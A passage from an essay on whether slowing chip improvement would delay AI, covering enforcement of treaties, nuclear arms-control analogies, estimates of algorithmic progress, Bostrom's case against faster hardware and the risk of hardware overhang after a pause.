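A freeze would also let companies that are behind catch up. If TSMC stopped improving its processes while SMIC kept improving its own, SMIC could match TSMC in the early 2030s. Burns would welcome more competitors, but more fabs in more countries would make a treaty harder to enforce. Barnett therefore wants governments to keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that seem unlikely to accept inspections.

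There may not be much time to prepare. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become common. If work began now, they would be common between 2032 and the end of 2034. By then, China may be making chips with its own EUV machines, which would give inspectors a second supply chain to monitor.

### Is it like stopping the spread of nuclear weapons?

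People have been too pessimistic about controlling dangerous technology before. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. *Slowing Moore's Law* counted only eight in 2012, and the usual count today is nine. Several countries gave up their weapons or programmes. New nuclear states have built fairly crude bombs, partly because advanced weapons require practical experience that few people have. Chipmaking also depends on such experience, and a leading-edge fab is harder to hide than a small weapons programme.

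But the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a better precedent for controlling who gets advanced chips than for slowing their improvement. Some early readers of the essay objected that the treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, so those five had every reason to support it. They also went on building more, and the world's total rose from fewer than 40,000 warheads in 1970 to more than 60,000 in 1986.

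Branwen replied that continuing Moore's law in defiance of a ban would be like building exponentially bigger bombs, which is far harder than building a single bomb. This argument is good for a country that starts with nothing, but much weaker for the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies already have the skills and would only have to continue their work.

Arms control between the superpowers is a closer parallel, because it limited countries that already had the technology. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 not to test weapons larger than 150 kilotons underground, and in 1991 to give up thousands of warheads each. Scher and colleagues cite both treaties as precedents. The treaties show that rivals will sometimes limit the quality and number of their own weapons.

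By then, however, each side had more warheads than it could plausibly use, so it lost little by giving some up. Better chips still bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and buyers want more of them. Governments would probably give up that money only if they feared the consequences of better chips about as much as they feared nuclear war. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for their treaty, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

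## If chips improved more slowly, how much would AI slow down?

Governments would be very unlikely to give up the income from better chips unless doing so slowed AI enough to matter. The slowdown would depend on how much computing power AI companies could still buy and how much of the shortfall they could make up with better methods.

### Three years without better chips

Suppose price-performance, which has grown 49% a year, stayed flat for three years while spending on AI chips kept growing 2.2-fold a year. The computing capacity sold would end up about 3.3 times lower than otherwise (1.49³), a loss of one year of growth at the recent rate. If spending stayed flat instead and chips kept improving, capacity sold would end up about 11 times lower (2.2³), a loss of two years of growth.

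The total capacity in use would fall behind more slowly, because it includes chips sold before the standstill. After three years without better chips, it would be 2.3 times lower than otherwise, a delay of about eight months. After three years of flat spending, it would be 4.5 times lower, a delay of about 15 months. As newer chips made up more of the total, these delays would grow towards the full one year and two years, respectively.

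These results depend on the growth rates. Since 2024 the capacity sold has grown only about 2.5-fold a year, so the same shortfall takes longer to make up. At that rate, three years without better chips would cause a delay of about 16 months, and three years of flat spending would cause one of about 20 months. If chips would otherwise have improved by only 32% a year, their average since the early 2010s, and spending still grew 2.2-fold a year, three years without better chips would cause a delay of about nine months.

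A bigger weakness is the assumption that buyers spend the same total amount whatever computing costs. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%, and constant spending implies an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 1.5, capacity sold would be six times lower after three years, and the delay would be 18 months. With an elasticity of 0.5, capacity sold would be 1.8 times lower, and the delay would be six months.

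If chips improved more slowly, AI companies might plausibly spend either less or more on computing. A company that expected cheap computing to make its products profitable would spend less if computing stayed expensive. A company racing a rival to train a better model might spend more, because it would need more chips to do so. But even a company willing to spend more might not be able to buy enough chips. If chips neither improved nor changed in price, spending 11 times as much after three years would mean buying 11 times as many chips, and chipmakers would struggle to build enough fabs in that time.

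Spending is also unlikely to keep growing 2.2-fold a year, because that would take it from $196 billion in 2025 to more than $2 trillion in 2028. Its growth may slow even if nobody intervenes, and that could delay AI more than a complete halt in chip improvement would.

### Chips already in use

Chips already installed would keep working. The big cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over five to six years in their accounts, but chips can last longer. Microsoft was still renting out Nvidia's P100 in 2023, seven years after the chip came out. Owners often replace a working chip because a new one does much more with the same electricity and floor space. If new chips were no better, owners would have less reason to replace old ones, which would soften the effect of a standstill.

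When sales are growing quickly, most chips in use are new, so their lifespan has little effect on total capacity. Suppose capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, every chip fails after exactly six years, and factories suddenly stop making AI chips. The world would still have 97% of its capacity after three years and about 70% after five. A halt in production would therefore stop growth right away, but AI companies would keep most of their existing capacity for years.

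AI companies could also protect their largest projects from a shortage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5-fold a year. That is faster than chip sales have grown, partly because companies have used more chips for each model and trained for longer. They could do more of both by leaving less computing for customers and smaller experiments, but only up to a point.

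### How fast methods improve

Better methods let developers do more with the chips they have. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If a treaty limits training to 10²⁴ calculations and a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ to train today, better methods would bring that model under the limit in about four years at the slow rate or 13 months at the fast one.

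The 3-fold estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. The 60-fold estimate, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later training, which teaches a model to reason or follow instructions. Scher tracked the least training computation any model had used to reach each level of benchmark score, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold.

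Scher's figures describe catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier. A latecomer already knows that the goal is possible and can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities and took 3% as much computing to train. Estimates usually leave out the computing that went into the larger model. Nobody can directly observe how fast methods are improving at the frontier, because that would require training a huge model with old methods for comparison.

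The estimated rate of improvement also depends on the test. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guesses that methods improved about 4.5-fold a year on practical tasks such as programming, but somewhat less than 3-fold at predicting text. Developers had shifted their attention from prediction to better data and to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well.

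There is also very little data. Scher's estimates for individual benchmark levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of a similar method would imply progress of about 240-million-fold (5¹²) a year, because GPT-5 matched a rival only a month later with about a fifth of the training computation.

One critic told Scher that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable, and blamed two inefficient models for the high average. Scher recalculated without them and got 16-fold and 44-fold. The critic accepted this but still thought the results were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks. Scher's forecast is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

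Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI guide, gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. For the frontier, which matters most here, 3-fold to 10-fold is a reasonable working range.

### Do better methods need more chips?

A chip shortage would also slow the development of better methods if finding them requires large experiments, but not if it requires only clever people.

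*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measured how much computing it took to develop 36 methods used in pretraining two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Barnett read the paper that introduced each method, added up the calculations in its experiments, and recorded the speed of the hardware. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations on a single machine with eight P100 chips. A quarter of the methods needed a negligible number of calculations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without a full training run.

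Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed under a strict limit on computing. A cap equal to the computing used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably won't slow it much in rival countries. A standstill in chip improvement would be far milder than either cap, since it would leave developers with about a third of the computing they would otherwise have bought.

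The study leaves out failed experiments and later tests at full scale, so it understates how much computing the inventors and their successors used. It also misses methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret. But researchers with less computing would probably have used it more carefully. Past requirements may also be a poor guide to future ones, because experiments have been growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median new method in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, and Barnett expects that a cap at that level might slow progress.

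Large experiments probably matter more than Barnett's count suggests. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many improvements that look good in small tests but fail in large ones. Some methods also become more valuable as training uses more computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

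In *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Most of the other methods they tested gave small gains that did not grow with scale. If they are right, part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas is the growing benefit of a few old ones, and that part of progress would slow if training stopped growing. But their experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ calculations, and they extrapolated the results to models 100,000 times as large.

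Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and assume that progress in methods depends only on computing for experiments. Let A be the efficiency of AI methods and E the computing that companies use for experiments. Then

dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) · E^λ

This has the same form as the research model for chips, with experiments in place of researchers. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. If computing for both training and experiments grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

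Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth in computing slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the old trend suggests. To test the model, they compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and of Qwen 2.5 and found that time horizons rose fairly steadily with training computation. This supports the link between computing and ability, but it does not show that experiments are the bottleneck for new methods.

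The table shows what these views imply for the two standstills, assuming that the computing used for training and experiments grows as fast as chip sales, 3.3-fold a year, and that better methods multiply its effect.

| Progress in AI methods | Delay to AI from three years without better chips | Delay to AI from three years of level spending |
|---|---|---|
| Depends entirely on computing | 12 months | 24 months |
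| 3-fold a year regardless of computing | 6 months | 12 months |
| 10-fold a year regardless of computing | 4 months | 8 months |
| 60-fold a year regardless of computing | 3 months | 5 months |

Three years without better chips would therefore delay AI by between four months and a year. The bottom row mostly applies to companies that copy the leaders, and these companies would hardly be affected.

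Recent events suggest that AI progress depends on more than computing. Growth in the world's AI computing capacity has slowed since 2023, yet the evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, mostly because AI now helps with the research. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, and Anthropic's own computing capacity may have grown much faster than the world's.

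OpenAI's experience gives more support to the importance of chips. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text about seven times as fast since early 2026 as they did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. The measure omits reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so it misses much of the improvement before 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), prediction hardly improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, while reasoning training made the models far more capable.

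Automation could eventually make chips more important to research. A survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, once suggested that talent limited most of them more than computing did. But automated researchers would run on chips, so a company with fewer chips would have fewer of these researchers and smaller experiments. Better methods would still allow more research per chip, a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues rule out by assumption.

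### Bostrom's case against faster hardware

Someone who thinks faster hardware makes AI more dangerous might welcome even a delay of a few months. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it probably does. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on the book, summarises the argument.

Better hardware brings powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control it. It also lets developers succeed with less understanding by using more computation. Today's language models are a fairly good example. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes pretraining as a simple process whose results are hard to interpret, and says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at each level of predictive accuracy.

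Cheap hardware could also make the transition to superhuman AI faster. If plenty of chips are available when somebody discovers the right method, the new AI can use them at once, and people have less opportunity to respond or to limit how much hardware it gets. Bostrom sees one possible advantage in a fast transition, which is that a single power is more likely to end up in charge and prevent destructive competition. Cheap hardware also helps small projects compete, and Bostrom expects them to be less careful about safety. A drawback of slower chip progress is that it would leave powerful AI to the richest companies.

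Bostrom reaches this conclusion from what he calls the impersonal perspective, which counts future generations as well as people alive today. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to want faster progress, because advanced technology might save those people from dying of old age or disease.

Kenzi Amodei agrees that Bostrom is probably right overall, but objects to two steps in his argument. One is the claim that waiting without advanced AI is much less dangerous than creating it. Amodei questions this using the Great Filter. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and have found no sign of anyone else, so something must stop nearly all life from spreading through space, according to this idea. One way of reasoning about our position suggests the obstacle probably lies ahead of us.

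We would see an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread across the universe, so that obstacle can't be such an AI. Some other danger, perhaps one nobody has thought of, would have to stop civilisations before they got that far. If so, delaying AI would leave humanity exposed to that danger for longer. Some readers replied that an AI could destroy a civilisation without colonising space. Others thought that known dangers looked too weak to stop almost every civilisation, so the obstacle was more likely to be in our past, perhaps in the origin of life. The argument rests on too many guesses to be much use in deciding chip policy.

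Amodei's other, more practical objection is that anyone who wants to slow chips has to account for benefits that nobody can yet name. Bostrom accepts that better hardware has done a lot of good, for example by making the internet possible, but suggests that we now have enough hardware for people to communicate and think together. Someone could have said the same in the 1960s and been wrong.

### Chips that wait for a pause to end

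Bostrom's worry about a sudden transition is usually called hardware overhang, a build-up of computing power that AI developers aren't using but could suddenly start to use. It is a common objection to pausing AI. Suppose governments banned the training of more capable models for three years but let chipmakers continue. If chip sales kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the world would have 36 times as much capacity when the ban ended. Companies could run existing models on the new chips during the ban, then switch much of that capacity to training as soon as it ended.

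If chips improved more slowly, this store of computing capacity would be smaller than otherwise, but it would still grow. With no improvement in chips, it would grow 16-fold over the three years, or 4.6-fold if spending also stayed level. It would stop growing only if chip production halted. Engineers could keep designing better chips during a halt, so the first chips made afterward would add computing faster than those made before it.

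Slowing chips without pausing AI creates no overhang of this kind, because developers keep using each new chip as it arrives.

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts looked for similar cases in other technologies, in which an outside event, such as a ban or a war, stopped progress while some important input kept improving, and the technology then grew rapidly back to its old trend. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies, which found no good example.

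The land speed record came closest to catching up after an outside interruption. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the old trend before progress stopped again. Optical cables did catch up after a pause, but the pause was caused by a technical problem that took three simultaneous changes to solve. When the United States ended its ban on alcohol in 1933, Americans were drinking less than before the ban, which gives no sign that the cost of making alcohol had suddenly fallen.

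AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and engineers move elsewhere while it lasts. The input may also stop improving if it loses its main customer. This last reason didn't apply to jet engines, which didn't depend on racing cars, but it applies strongly to AI, because AI companies buy most of the advanced chips that would otherwise pile up.

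Some readers argued that pauses in important technologies are so rare that finding no overhang is weak evidence about what would happen after another pause. One suggested the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as a possible example of an overhang. The treaties limited warships while aircraft kept improving, and the United States later built aircraft carriers in great numbers. The researcher who did the search checked this case and found the records unreliable, and a naval historian attributed the carrier building to World War II. Another reader pointed to AI itself, where researchers have often broken records soon after getting better hardware.

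OpenAI's jump in 2026 may be a recent example. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and a store of unused computing power within a few months. This fits OpenAI's own explanation, but it is an outsider's guess, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the jump may partly reflect how OpenAI measured it. Even if the guess is right, AI Impacts would not have counted the case, because the delay was caused by a technical problem rather than a ban.

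Companies might still come out of a ban with less unused capacity than OpenAI had after its delay, because OpenAI kept its engineers and continued buying chips while it was stuck. A government that wanted to end a pause safely could also let companies gradually start using their accumulated chips for training, provided it had kept track of where the chips were.
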